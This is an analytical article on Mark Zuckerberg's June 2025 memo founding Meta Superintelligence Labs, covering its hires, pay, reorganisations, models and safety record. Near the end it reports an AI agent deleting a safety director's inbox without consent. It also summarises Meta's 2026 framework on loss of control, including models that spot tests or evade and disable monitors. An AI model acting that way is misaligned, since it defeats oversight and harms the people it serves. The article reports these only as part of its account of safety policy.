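# Mark Zuckerberg's Memo of 30 June 2025 Creating Meta Superintelligence Labs

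## How the memo came about and what it says

On Monday 30 June 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive of Meta, told staff in a memo that all of the company's work on artificial intelligence would move into a new body called Meta Superintelligence Labs, or MSL. Alexandr Wang, the 28-year-old who had until then run the data company Scale AI, would lead it with Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software site GitHub. Zuckerberg said its aim was "personal superintelligence for everyone". Superintelligence, loosely, is AI that outperforms humans at most or all intellectual tasks.

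The memo leaked within hours. Bloomberg reported it first, quoting a few lines from a copy its reporters had seen. An updated version of that story, Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Debuts Meta ‘Superintelligence’ Group, More Hires* (2025), is time-stamped 6:39 pm UTC (2:39 pm in New York). CNBC released the full text the same day, according to Shibu's *Mark Zuckerberg Reveals Meta Superintelligence Labs, Names Who He Poached From OpenAI* (2025). Fortune also printed it, from a copy obtained by its reporter Sharon Goldman. Readers can therefore compare the memo with the press coverage, which differs from it in places.

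### From Llama 4 to the Scale AI deal

Meta's language models are called Llama, and outsiders can download their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The 2023 and 2024 releases were successful, but Llama 4, released in April 2025, was not. Goldman (2025), in *Meta’s ‘superintelligence’ effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble*, called it a flop and listed complaints that the release looked rushed, that Meta was not open enough about the model, and that Meta might have inflated its test scores. Quartz went further, reporting that researchers had largely concluded that Meta designed the model to look more advanced than it was.

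Meta had advertised Behemoth, the largest version, as its most powerful model, but repeatedly postponed its release. The Wall Street Journal, as relayed by Quartz, attributed the delays to Meta's leaders doubting that it improved enough on earlier models. Meta also had no "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba all had one. Meta was also losing researchers who might have fixed these problems. By the end of June, 11 of the 14 behind the original Llama had left, according to Maginative's *Meta Goes All-In on ‘Superintelligence’ with Scale AI’s Alexandr Wang*.

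Zuckerberg began asking people outside the company for advice. In April 2025 he sent Wang, who was in a staff meeting, a WhatsApp message asking if there was time for a call. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) recounts the story, which the two told on a podcast in October 2026. Zuckerberg remembered the call as lasting about 44 minutes. Two days later Wang sent him a long document setting out what Wang would do in Zuckerberg's position. Its main idea was that Meta did not need many people, because what mattered was "talent density", the share of the group who are exceptional. It also called for a willingness to start from scratch, which suited Zuckerberg, who was unhappy with Llama 4's direction and ready to rebuild the team.

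The two main figures in this founding story told it eighteen months afterwards, in the week they were promoting a new model. The original recording is Cheeky Pint (2026), in *Muse Wonder*. It was a friendly setting, since the host, John Collison, co-founded the payments company Stripe, whose chief executive sits on Meta's board. The outline is still credible, because Fortune reported in June 2025 that Zuckerberg and Wang had started spending more time together that April, and the memo uses some of the plan's vocabulary.

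Meta hired Wang as part of a deal in which it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI. Wang had co-founded the company in 2016, and it employs contractors around the world to label the data that AI companies train their models on. Meta was already an investor and a customer. According to Huxiu's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026), a Chinese translation of a long interview with Wang, the deal took five or six weeks from the first call. Goldman pointed out that buying just under half of a company while hiring its chief executive had become standard practice. Microsoft had done something similar with the start-up Inflection, Amazon with Adept and Google with Character AI. Antitrust regulators find it harder to block such deals than acquisitions.

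Fortune reported that Meta had also tried and failed to buy Safe Superintelligence, the company of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine. Bloomberg's story on the memo, available in full as NDTV's *Meta Superintelligence Labs* (2025), reported that Meta had held talks with the video-generation company Runway and was expected to buy PlayAI, a small voice-replication start-up. The memo's only reference to any of these efforts is Zuckerberg's remark that he had spent months meeting people at "promising startups".

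### The memo from top to bottom

Zuckerberg opened with the claim that, as AI progress accelerates, "developing superintelligence is coming into sight". He then predicted a new era for humanity and promised to do "what it takes for Meta to lead the way". He gave no argument for the claim, no date, and no description of what such a system would do. An internal announcement may not be the place for an argument, but this is the largest claim in the memo, and he spent two sentences on it before moving on to how the work would be organised.

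MSL was to bring together, under one head, "all of our foundations, product, and FAIR teams" and a new lab to build the next generation of models. The foundations and product teams had been set up only a month earlier. On 27 May Meta's chief product officer, Chris Cox, had split the company's AI staff in two, as Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025) reported. An AI products team took charge of the Meta AI assistant and the AI features inside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. A unit called AGI Foundations took Llama, along with work on reasoning, multimedia and voice. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI at about the human level across a wide range of work.) FAIR, the Fundamental AI Research group that Meta had founded in 2013, stayed separate from both. Cox said he wanted to give each organisation more ownership of its work.

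This was a larger change for FAIR than the memo's wording suggests. FAIR's founder, Yann LeCun, was still Meta's chief scientist. He disliked even the term AGI and had publicly doubted that language models would ever reach human-level intelligence. FAIR had never claimed to be pursuing superintelligence, as Goldman noted three weeks before the memo, but it now belonged to an organisation with that word in its name. Zuckerberg did not mention LeCun or the two heads of AGI Foundations, Ahmad Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel.

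Wang became Chief AI Officer, a new post, and head of MSL. Zuckerberg called Wang "the most impressive founder of his generation" and praised Wang's "clear sense of the historic importance of superintelligence". Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*, saw a risk in Wang's entrepreneurial background, since Wang is not a computer scientist and would be in charge of many people who are.

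Friedman's position is less clear. Zuckerberg wrote that Friedman would "partner with Alex to lead MSL" and would head AI products and applied research. Fortune read this as joint leadership, while Bloomberg described a group under Wang, with Friedman as partner. Zuckerberg also wrote that "Nat will work with Connor to define his role going forward," referring to Connor Hayes, whom Cox had put in charge of the AI products team in May. "His" could refer to either man, but it most likely meant Hayes, since Friedman had just received responsibility for the products Hayes was running.

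Friedman already had ties to the others. Zuckerberg mentioned that Friedman had served on an outside advisory group for Meta for a year. Goldman reported a connection that the memo leaves out: Friedman was a longtime investor in Scale AI and had co-hosted one of its conferences in 2023.

After naming the two leaders, Zuckerberg listed eleven new recruits, with a line on each one's past work. Jackson (2025) counts seven from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, and one each from Anthropic and the start-up Sesame.

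Meta planned to keep improving its existing models with Llama 4.1 and 4.2, which would power Meta AI, the assistant that Zuckerberg said more than a billion people used each month. "In parallel", the new lab would begin research on the next generation of models, "to get to the frontier in the next year or ...". The frontier is the highest level of capability that any AI developer has reached at a given time.

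Wang's April advice is easy to recognise here. Zuckerberg described the new lab's founding group as a "small talent-dense effort" and said that Meta would ask only "several people" from its existing AI staff to join. The memo also shows a willingness to start again, though in a softer form. The fresh start would take place in a separate group, while Llama stayed in the plan and its staff kept their work. Zuckerberg did not mention that he had been unhappy with the model.

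The deadline is the part of the memo that is easiest to check. Shibu reported that the next models would debut "in the next year or so", but Zuckerberg used those words about reaching the frontier. That is harder, because a company can release a model on time and still be behind. It is still a modest goal for a memo that begins with superintelligence, since reaching the frontier means catching up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, none of which claimed to have built a superintelligence in June 2025.

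### Four advantages

Near the end Zuckerberg wrote that Meta was "uniquely positioned to deliver superintelligence to the world" and gave four reasons.

The first was money for computing power. Zuckerberg wrote that Meta's business could pay for "significantly more compute than smaller labs". Few companies could match Meta's resources. Advertising brought in more than $40 billion a quarter, and Meta planned to spend between $64 billion and $72 billion on data centres in 2025, compared with capital spending of $28 billion in 2023. But Zuckerberg was comparing Meta only with smaller labs. Google and Microsoft were also spending tens of billions, and OpenAI, though small by revenue, had announced plans to invest $500 billion with partners. Goldman mentioned all three companies in her report on the memo, and added that Meta was itself seeking $29 billion from private investors to help build its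 data centres.

The second advantage was Meta's experience with products that reach billions of people, which is easy to accept, although Google could claim the same. The third was Meta's lead in AI glasses and other wearables. Zuckerberg did not explain how glasses help anyone to develop superintelligence, but he wrote "deliver", and glasses would help with that because a personal assistant could see and hear through them.

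The fourth reason is that "our company structure allows us to move with vastly greater conviction and boldness." This refers to Zuckerberg's control of the votes. Meta's publicly traded Class A shares have one vote each, while its Class B shares, nearly all of which Zuckerberg owns, have ten. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator, lists 2,196,045,588 Class A and 342,377,716 Class B shares as of 24 April 2026. Class B therefore has about 3.42 billion of the 5.62 billion votes, or 61%. *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal on the website of the investor network PRI, gives the same 61% and puts Zuckerberg's share of the company's stock at roughly 13%.

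Zuckerberg can therefore outvote all the other shareholders combined. In May 2026 Meta's annual meeting rejected a slate of proposals from outside investors, as Barchart reported. One proposal listed in Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) concerned the two-class structure, which the board defended because it lets directors and managers "focus on the long term". The board also opposed a proposal to publish voting results separately for each class. Without those figures, a proposal's defeat shows what Zuckerberg wanted but very little about other shareholders' views.

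Zuckerberg told the Cheeky Pint podcast that at the end of 2025 Meta was deciding whether to commit something like $100 billion or $200 billion before anyone had seen the models it would pay for. Wang recalled the finance chief, Susan Li, saying repeatedly that the results would be "very, very bad in financial terms" if the model failed. Meta went ahead. Unlike Zuckerberg, a chief executive whom investors could remove would have had to persuade them first, though he or she might have made the same decision. In a magazine profile that Wang's interviewer read aloud and Huxiu translated, Zuckerberg said he can keep going for a very long time because he cannot lose control of the company and Meta has no need to raise more money.

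Zuckerberg's conviction does not guarantee that he is right. The same voting control allowed him to put tens of billions of dollars into the metaverse, a project for shared virtual worlds that, in Witman's summary, few people wanted to live in. The memo presents the structure only as a strength. It does not discuss who would check the decisions of someone in sole command of a superintelligence, nor does it discuss safety more generally.

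### Things the memo does not contain

The memo does not define "superintelligence" or "personal superintelligence". The latter is its stated vision and appears at the beginning and again near the end. Journalists supplied their own, conflicting definitions of superintelligence.

Bloomberg gave the weakest definition of superintelligence, describing systems that can complete tasks "as well as or even better than humans". Shibu defined it as AI that surpasses human intelligence. Fortune's summary, printed above the memo, described AI that performs beyond human level at most cognitive tasks. Fortune drafted the summary with the help of generative AI, and an editor checked it. Goldman, writing in Fortune the same day, warned that there is no agreed definition, then gave a much stronger one: an intelligence that vastly surpasses humans in virtually every domain, including scientific creativity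 and social skills. Three weeks earlier, Goldman had described a system that could surpass the collective intelligence of humanity.

These definitions differ greatly. A system that does office work as well as a competent employee would meet Bloomberg's definition, but under Goldman's definitions it would be AGI at best, not superintelligence. Whether superintelligence was "coming into sight" in June 2025 depends almost entirely on which definition Zuckerberg had in mind, which readers can't tell from the memo.

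Some reports also attributed words to the memo that are not in it. Durán, in *Meta’s Zuckerberg launches ‘superintelligence labs’ unit*, a short item for the Australian outlet Capital Brief, wrote that Zuckerberg said in the memo that Meta would spend "hundreds of billions" on AI projects and research in the coming years. The published text does not contain that phrase or mention any sum of money.

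Durán named Bloomberg as the source, and the phrase comes from Bloomberg's story. After quoting the memo's opening lines, the story turns to background and reports that Zuckerberg "has said" Meta will put "hundreds of billions" into AI over the coming years. He had said this on an earlier occasion, which Bloomberg did not date, and the quotations that follow come from the previous summer. Durán's item repeats the wording almost exactly but attributes it to the memo. The same sentence also attributes Bloomberg's definition of superintelligence to the memo, so Zuckerberg appears to have promised systems that do tasks as well as or better than humans, a promise the memo does not contain.

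The confusion is easy to fall into because Zuckerberg made the pledge publicly two weeks after the memo. The Independent's *Mark Zuckerberg to invest hundreds of billions into AI* reported his announcement on 14 July 2025 that Meta would invest hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres for superintelligence. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported that the first cluster, Prometheus, was due in 2026 and that another, Hyperion, could grow to five gigawatts over several years.

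It is unclear who wrote the memo. In the October 2026 interview that Huxiu translated, Wang said that when MSL was founded Zuckerberg put out a memo on personal superintelligence, which Wang, Friedman and some colleagues had helped to write. He added that many of its ideas were an early sketch of Muse, the personal agent that Meta released in September 2026. This description fits the public letter that Zuckerberg signed a month later much better than the 30 June memo, which praises Wang and Friedman in the third person and has almost nothing on what a personal AI would do. Wang did speak of June 2025, though, and may have confused the two documents.

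## The people it announced and the promises it made

The longest part of the memo lists eleven researchers and engineers who had joined Meta that day or in the few weeks before. Zuckerberg gave each person's credits in one line, shortened here.

| Name | Previous employer | Work Zuckerberg credited |
|---|---|---|
| Trapit Bansal | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on chains of thought; o-series models |
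| Shuchao Bi | OpenAI | GPT-4o voice mode; o4-mini |
| Huiwen Chang | OpenAI | GPT-4o image generation; earlier image models at Google |
| Ji Lin | OpenAI | o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, Operator |
| Joel Pobar | Anthropic | Inference; earlier, 11 years at Meta |
| Jack Rae | Google DeepMind | Pre-training for Gemini; reasoning for Gemini 2.5 |
| Hongyu Ren | OpenAI | GPT-4o, o1-mini, o3, o4-mini |
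| Johan Schalkwyk | Sesame | Technical lead for Maya, a voice assistant |
| Pei Sun | Google DeepMind | Post-training, coding and reasoning for Gemini |
| Jiahui Yu | OpenAI | o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o; led the perception team |
| Shengjia Zhao | OpenAI | ChatGPT, GPT-4, GPT-4.1, o3; led work on synthetic data |

OpenAI's "o" models are reasoning models, the type Meta still lacked in June 2025. Eight of the eleven hires had worked on those or on reasoning for Google's Gemini, so Zuckerberg had evidently hired to fill that gap. The other three were Chang, who built image generators; Schalkwyk, who worked on voice; and Pobar, who worked on inference, or running a finished model for its users. The credits should be discounted somewhat, because five of the eleven have one for GPT-4o or a part of it, and "co-creator" doesn't show how much of a large team's work one person did.

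Some of the hires were only days old. A Bloomberg story carried by Fortune (2025) on 28 June reported that Meta had signed Yu, Bi, Zhao and Ren the day before. The list was also incomplete. eWeek's *Meta’s New Superintelligence Division* noted that it omitted Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, who had left OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta together the previous week. Daniel Gross, Friedman's business partner and the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, was also missing. He joined in July.

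### What Meta offered, and how rivals took it

The best-known pay figure comes from Sam Altman, chief executive of Meta's competitor OpenAI, who said publicly that Meta was offering some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, with yearly pay higher still. *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, recounts his claim and Meta's response. According to the article, Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that not everyone got such an offer, and that a small number of people in leadership posts would receive $100 million in total pay.

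Meta accepted the sum but disputed what it was for and how many people could expect it. A signing bonus rewards employees for joining, whereas a total package usually includes shares that they earn by staying for several years.

Later reports gave higher figures. The Decoder, a German site that covers AI, gave a reported maximum of $300 million over four years, or $75 million a year. The New York Times put the range of offers to staff at OpenAI and Google at $1 million to $100 million. Altman had an interest in making the offers sound extravagant, and Meta in making them sound rare. The press figures are ranges and maximums, so they don't show what any of the eleven received. 智东西 guessed that Yu was very likely one of the $100 million recruits, but its evidence was Yu's importance to the lab and an online joke comparing the move to Real Madrid's purchase of Cristiano Ronaldo.

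eWeek reported that Altman also said, on a podcast with his brother Jack, that "none of" OpenAI's best people had taken Meta's offers. If he meant to include the seven OpenAI researchers named in the memo, his claim is hard to reconcile with their work, since between them they are credited on most of OpenAI's recent models. It is even harder to reconcile with the fact that OpenAI was soon ready to take Zhao back. Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, began trying to recruit researchers themselves.

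Reporters had doubts about the strategy from the first day. Goldman described Zuckerberg as betting that "unlimited capital, top talent, and raw computing power will ensure victory". Seven weeks later, Goldman (2025), in *Meta wants to speed its race to ‘superintelligence’*, reported analysts' view that investors were still watching advertising revenue, regardless of what Meta was building in its labs.

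### Who stayed

Zhao almost became the first of the eleven to leave. In the Financial Times report *Zuckerberg’s AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave*, Murphy, Criddle and Hammond (2025) wrote that he threatened to quit within days of arriving and signed employment papers to return to OpenAI. Shortly afterwards, Meta gave him the title of chief AI scientist. Wagner (2025), in *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist*, had reported the appointment in late July as a straightforward promotion. The Financial Times relied on four unnamed sources, and Meta may have intended the post for Zhao anyway, but the order of events suggests the title helped keep him.

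Yu did leave. On 14 August 2026, fourteen months after joining, he announced that he would start a company to work on something vital to humanity's future that few people were exploring, but he did not say what it was. By then, according to 智东西, his team had released Muse Spark, the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, as well as the image and video generators Muse Image and Muse Video.

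The same article counted seven people of Chinese descent on the memo's list and named two departures, Yu and Ruoming Pang. Pang was never on the list, so six of the seven, evidently Bi, Chang, Lin, Ren, Sun and Zhao, were presumably still at Meta in mid-August 2026. The count does not cover Bansal, Pobar, Rae or Schalkwyk, and it is too early to establish who was there at the end of the year. But more than half of the eleven seem to have stayed for at least a year, which is better than the headlines of August 2025 suggested.

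Those headlines were about other people. Ethan Knight left the new lab, by then known as TBD Lab, within weeks of joining. Press reports said Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal had left too, but Meta's spokesman Dave Arnold told The Verge that neither had started work in the lab, according to *What’s really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs*. Rohan Varma and Chaya Nayak, who also left, had worked elsewhere in MSL, and Nayak went to OpenAI.

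The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025) relayed Arnold's statement a little differently, placing Verma and Agarwal in the wider organisation, and dismissed the distinction as "PR hair-splitting". That is fair as a judgement on Meta's ability to keep people, but the five who left do not count against the memo's list because none of them was among the eleven people on it.

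Andrew Tulloch, who joined later from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab and drew attention as one of the best-paid employees in the industry, also left in September 2026. Semafor broke the news in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (2026). A person briefed on the matter told Semafor that he had delayed leaving until Meta launched its Muse assistant. He and Yu both left after their work had shipped, which hurt Meta less than an exit like Knight's, though it still had to replace them.

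Of the two leaders, Wang was still running MSL in November 2026. Friedman was there until at least June that year, when Dawn Song, a computer-security professor at Berkeley, joined as a vice-president of AI research reporting to him. 机器之心's *计算机安全第一人宋晓冬，加入Meta*, a Chinese report on her move, calls Friedman the head of MSL, so there was still confusion over who led it a year after the memo.

Zuckerberg had also promised that "even more great people at all levels" would arrive in the coming weeks. He kept that promise, and hiring continued well beyond those weeks. Gross, Tulloch and Song joined, and 机器之心 reported that Denny Zhou, who founded the reasoning team behind Gemini, had moved to TBD Lab. In August 2026 Meta hired Luke Metz, who had left OpenAI for Thinking Machines and returned to OpenAI earlier that year. Fried (2026), in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*, called him the latest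 leading researcher to jump between rival labs. Much of Meta's turnover fits that pattern, through which it has both gained and lost researchers.

### Seven weeks of the original plan

On 19 August 2025, Wang ended the "parallel approach", in which Llama's teams and the new lab worked side by side. He split MSL into four groups in his own memo, as Outlook Business' *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to “Accelerate” Push Toward Superintelligence* reported, drawing on Bloomberg's account.

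Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs* describes four groups. Wang led TBD Lab, which was now responsible for both Llama and the next models. Rob Fergus led FAIR, which continued long-term research. Friedman led products and applied research, and MSL Infra ran the computing infrastructure. AGI Foundations, which had been responsible for Llama since May, ceased to exist.

Meta kept its promise to put all its AI work in one organisation but dropped the parallel approach inside it. Wang said the change was meant to speed up the work, which is plausible because two groups building large language models compete for the same chips and engineers. But this was Meta's third AI structure in twelve weeks, counting Cox's split in May, and many staff had to change teams again.

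The August reorganisation involved no layoffs, according to a person familiar with it, but in October Meta cut roughly 600 positions from its AI division, as Smith (2025) wrote in Fortune. MSL had about 3,000 employees that year, so the cuts affected perhaps a fifth or a sixth of its staff. Zuckerberg had made no promise about jobs in the memo. But he had described adding a small, exceptional group to Meta's existing teams, and those teams might reasonably have taken "we're committed to continuing to build out these models" as a sign that their work was safe.

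Business Insider had already reported tension between the highly paid newcomers and the existing researchers, some of whom threatened to quit, according to *Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, is walking away after 12 years*.

LeCun was the most prominent person to leave. He had reported to Wang since MSL was created. In November 2025 he confirmed that he would leave at the end of the year to start a company building systems that "understand the physical world", remember, reason and plan. Capital Brief quoted him as saying that pursuing "advanced machine intelligence" in an independent entity would maximise its impact. FAIR had used the same phrase to describe its own goal, which he would now pursue outside Meta. Meta said it would be a partner in the new company.

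Smith attributed LeCun's departure to a disagreement about how to reach AGI and how much room there is for research in an industry driven by product deadlines. This seems right, and given LeCun's doubts about language models, the memo made the disagreement hard to avoid.

Meta was still reorganizing in 2026, this time around AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for users. Emily Dalton Smith, who led the product side of the AI for Work initiative, left in June, months after taking the post. Reuters saw an internal memo about her departure, according to The News International's *Meta’s top AI product executive is leaving the company* (2026).

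### Llama 4.1, Llama 4.2 and the frontier

The promise about Llama is the one Meta most clearly broke. Meta seems never to have released Llama 4.1 or 4.2. Llama 4 was still the newest version in January 2026, and in April a different model replaced it in the Meta AI assistant. Dropping Llama contradicted what Zuckerberg told staff in June 2025, though it may well have been sensible given what he later said about its direction.

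The replacement, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026, a little over nine months after the memo and well within Zuckerberg's deadline of "the next year or so". This was fast for a company that had no reasoning model when he wrote the memo. Muse Spark ranked among the top five models in tests by Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that compares models, but it was not yet at the frontier because other developers' models still ranked higher.

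Meta kept updating Muse Spark. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), dated 2 September, compares the model's scores with those of OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 5, both at their highest reasoning settings. The choice of rivals indicates that Meta thought its model was in their class, but the comparison is weak evidence that it was, since Meta chose the tests.

On 12 October 2026 Meta released Muse Wonder, which Witman describes as the lab's first model that Meta calls frontier-class. By that label, Meta reached the frontier fifteen and a half months after the memo, which is about as long as "a year or so" can mean.

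In its headline on the release, VentureBeat credited Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full with frontier performance. It added that only Muse Wonder was available through Meta's API, which outside developers use to build on its models. That makes Muse Wonder Full harder for outsiders to test.

Meta therefore built a competitive model on time, but whether it has reached the frontier depends on how strictly the word is defined. Meta uses "frontier" for a class that can include models from several companies at once, and by that definition Zuckerberg kept his promise a little late. Getting "to the frontier" more naturally means matching the best model anyone has built, and Meta's use of the label doesn't establish that it has done so.

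### The cheque

Zuckerberg kept at least the spending part of his promise about computing power. Meta's capital spending for 2025 came to $72.2 billion, the top of its planned range, and by October 2026 it expected to spend $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, according to Witman. That is about 1.8 to 2 times the 2025 total, and investors reacted nervously to each increase.

Capital spending is only a rough measure of the advantage over smaller labs that the memo described. Meta's figure includes machines used to choose advertisements and rank posts, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing capacity, so the capital spending on it appears in other companies' accounts. Spending also does not show which company has the better models. In September 2026, Meta was still comparing Muse Spark with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, presumably two of the smaller labs Zuckerberg had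 in mind.

The pay packages are small compared with Meta's capital spending. Even if each of the eleven received the highest reported amount, $300 million over four years, which is very unlikely, together they would cost Meta $825 million a year, a little over 1% of its capital spending in 2025. If a few exceptional people make that spending even slightly more productive, they are worth the money. This is the strongest argument for Wang's principle of "talent density", and it explains why Zuckerberg was willing to pay sums that looked absurd next to an ordinary salary.

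Zuckerberg and Wang defended the strategy in October 2026. Zuckerberg told the Cheeky Pint podcast that he had needed someone who could persuade the best researchers to leave their labs for Meta. He recalled asking, before Meta committed the money, "Alex, you sure this is going to work?" They could point to the Muse app, which became the most popular free app in Apple's American store after its launch on 8 September. Witman cites an estimate by the data firm Sensor Tower that it had 2.5 million downloads in about two weeks. That is a good start for a new product, but very small compared with the billion monthly users Zuckerberg claimed for Meta AI in the memo.

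The critics were wrong to expect the team to fall apart before it produced anything. They have a better case on morale, since the hiring caused resentment among people already at Meta, and LeCun's exit and 600 job cuts followed within five months. Susan Li, the finance chief, set a simpler test when she warned Wang about the model: "If it's good, it's all good." Meta calls Muse Wonder frontier-class, but neither that label nor 2.5 million downloads of a free app shows whether the model is good enough to justify a 2026 bill of at least $130 billion.

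## What the memo leaves out about safety

The memo, which Fortune printed in full, does not contain the words "safety", "safe", "risk", "harm", "responsible", "alignment", "security" or "control". It also does not mention open source, although Llama's downloadable weights had long set Meta apart from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Zuckerberg credits none of the eleven hires with safety work. He mentions that three of them, Bi, Ren and Sun, had worked on post-training, but he does not connect that work to safety. They may well have had relevant experience, since post-training is the stage at which developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests.

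Zuckerberg could have mentioned safety in the opening, where he predicts a new era for humanity, or in the list of Meta's advantages, which ends with the "conviction and boldness" that his voting control allows. Boldness is useful to a company that has fallen behind, but it is less reassuring in someone who can overrule everybody else on whether to release a dangerous model.

### How much to read into the silence

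The omission suggests that safety was not a priority for MSL. Employees learn from a memo like this what their new bosses care about, and Zuckerberg wrote about products, computing power, talent and a deadline. He also claimed that superintelligence was coming into sight, so one might expect him to write at least a sentence about what could go wrong.

But the memo was a staffing announcement, so the omission of safety does not show that Meta was neglecting it. Zuckerberg also left out privacy and the legal scrutiny of Meta's data practices, which Fortune mentioned in its summary. A month later, in the July letter, he did write about the risks of superintelligence and the need for care over open-sourcing, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*.

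Meta also already had a safety policy, the Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 (Meta, 2025), which covered two areas of risk: cybersecurity, and chemical and biological weapons. For each area, the framework listed catastrophic outcomes to prevent, such as AI breaking into a well-defended corporate network without human help, or small groups with little skill obtaining known biological weapons. It also described "threat scenarios" that could lead to those outcomes, and Meta promised to test whether its models made these scenarios possible.

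The test results would place a model at one of three risk levels. A "moderate" model gives no significant help with any threat scenario, and Meta could release it. A "high" model gives significant help, but not enough to carry a scenario out, and Meta would hold it back until safeguards reduced the risk to moderate. A model is "critical" if a scenario could not happen without it and Meta could not mitigate the risk. Meta would stop developing such a model.

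This was a real commitment, at least on paper, and it applied to the next-generation models in the memo because it covered Meta's future models at or beyond the frontier. But it barely addressed superintelligence. Its threat scenarios involved people misusing a model, not a model escaping its makers' control. Meta mentioned deception only as a possible reason for unreliable tests, and automated AI research only as a way a model could become more capable.

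Meta defended this narrow scope as a way to avoid spreading its efforts over "a wide range of theoretical risks" that the technology it was building might not present. Less than five months later, Zuckerberg told staff they were building towards superintelligence, which made that defence much weaker.

The framework also left release decisions to an unnamed "leadership team". Zuckerberg put Meta's research and product groups under Wang without saying who in MSL would make those decisions. So although Meta had a safety policy when he wrote the memo, the policy did not fit the project he was announcing.

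Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune (2025) in December that many companies were chasing superintelligence without a plan for managing it safely, and that expert reviewers found this "kind of jarring". Tegmark is also an MIT professor, and the institute is a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. He was talking about its assessment of eight companies, including Meta, and not about the memo.

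### Two founders who did put safety first

Discussing safety in the memo would not have guaranteed that Meta acted more safely. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. OpenAI warned that superintelligence could lead to human extinction, set a four-year deadline, and promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

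The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the computing power OpenAI had promised it.

Sutskever launched Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said it would build a single product, a safe superintelligence, and that its business model would protect the work from short-term commercial pressure. The company's record is harder to judge because it had released nothing when Gross, its chief executive, left for Meta a year later.

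OpenAI's case is more instructive because the company made a specific promise about safety and broke it within a year. Zuckerberg made no such promise, but judging MSL's conduct by his silence would be as much of a mistake as judging OpenAI's by its promise.

### The people responsible

On 8 July, eight days after the memo, TBPN Digest's *Meta's Super Intelligence Lab talent surge* (2025) reported that Summer Yue, Scale AI's vice-president of research, had joined Wang at MSL to work on safety and alignment (getting an AI to behave as people intend). The digest is a weak source and misspells Yue's name, but Yue was later the contact for the lab's first safety report. MSL also has an alignment team. One member, Felix Binder, works on shaping a model's values and identity early in training, according to *Felix Binder*, his profile on the site of MATS, a research training programme.

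404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox* reported that the lab's director of safety and alignment had to intervene quickly when an AI agent began clearing out her inbox without her consent. She called it a "rookie mistake". This one incident is poor evidence of how well the lab works, but it is a small example of the problem her team is supposed to solve.

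A larger hiring effort failed. In June 2026 Meta recruited Bo Li, Sanmi Koyejo and Dawn Song, three founders of the security start-up Virtue AI, and other members of its team. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) described the move as an attempt to strengthen security around AI agents. By 2 October Meta was letting the Virtue hires go. According to Gold's *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (2026), Meta spokesman Andy Stone blamed clashing work styles and said MSL remained focused on safety, alignment and frontier risk.

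Stone's explanation may be complete, but the timing was bad. Meta had launched its Muse agent less than a month before, and ten days later it released Muse Wonder, a model built for agents.

### A second framework

Meta replaced its framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on 8 April 2026, the day it released Muse Spark. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called the new version more rigorous. Its main addition is a third area of risk, loss of control. Meta defines this as a situation in which people can no longer steer, change, confine or switch off AI systems that could have a significant effect on the world, and have no feasible way to regain that power.

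Meta concentrated on two safeguards whose failure could lead to disasters, rather than trying to list the disasters themselves. The first is testing a model before deployment, which could fail if AI speeds up its own development until new abilities appear faster than Meta can test them, or if a model recognises a test and behaves differently. The second is monitoring a model in use, which could fail if the model disables the monitor or learns to evade it. Focusing on these safeguards is a sensible way to make a vague danger measurable, and it fills the most serious gap in the 2025 version.

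Meta also changed what it promises to do at each level.

| Level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate | Release | Deploy |

A critical rating used to mean stopping development, and now it means continuing under conditions. The underlying rules have changed less than the new labels suggest. In 2025 Meta could already resume developing a critical model once it had "identified" adequate mitigations. Now it has to define, implement and validate them first, which is stricter. The critical level is also broader, because it includes models that could contribute substantially to a catastrophe while still in development.

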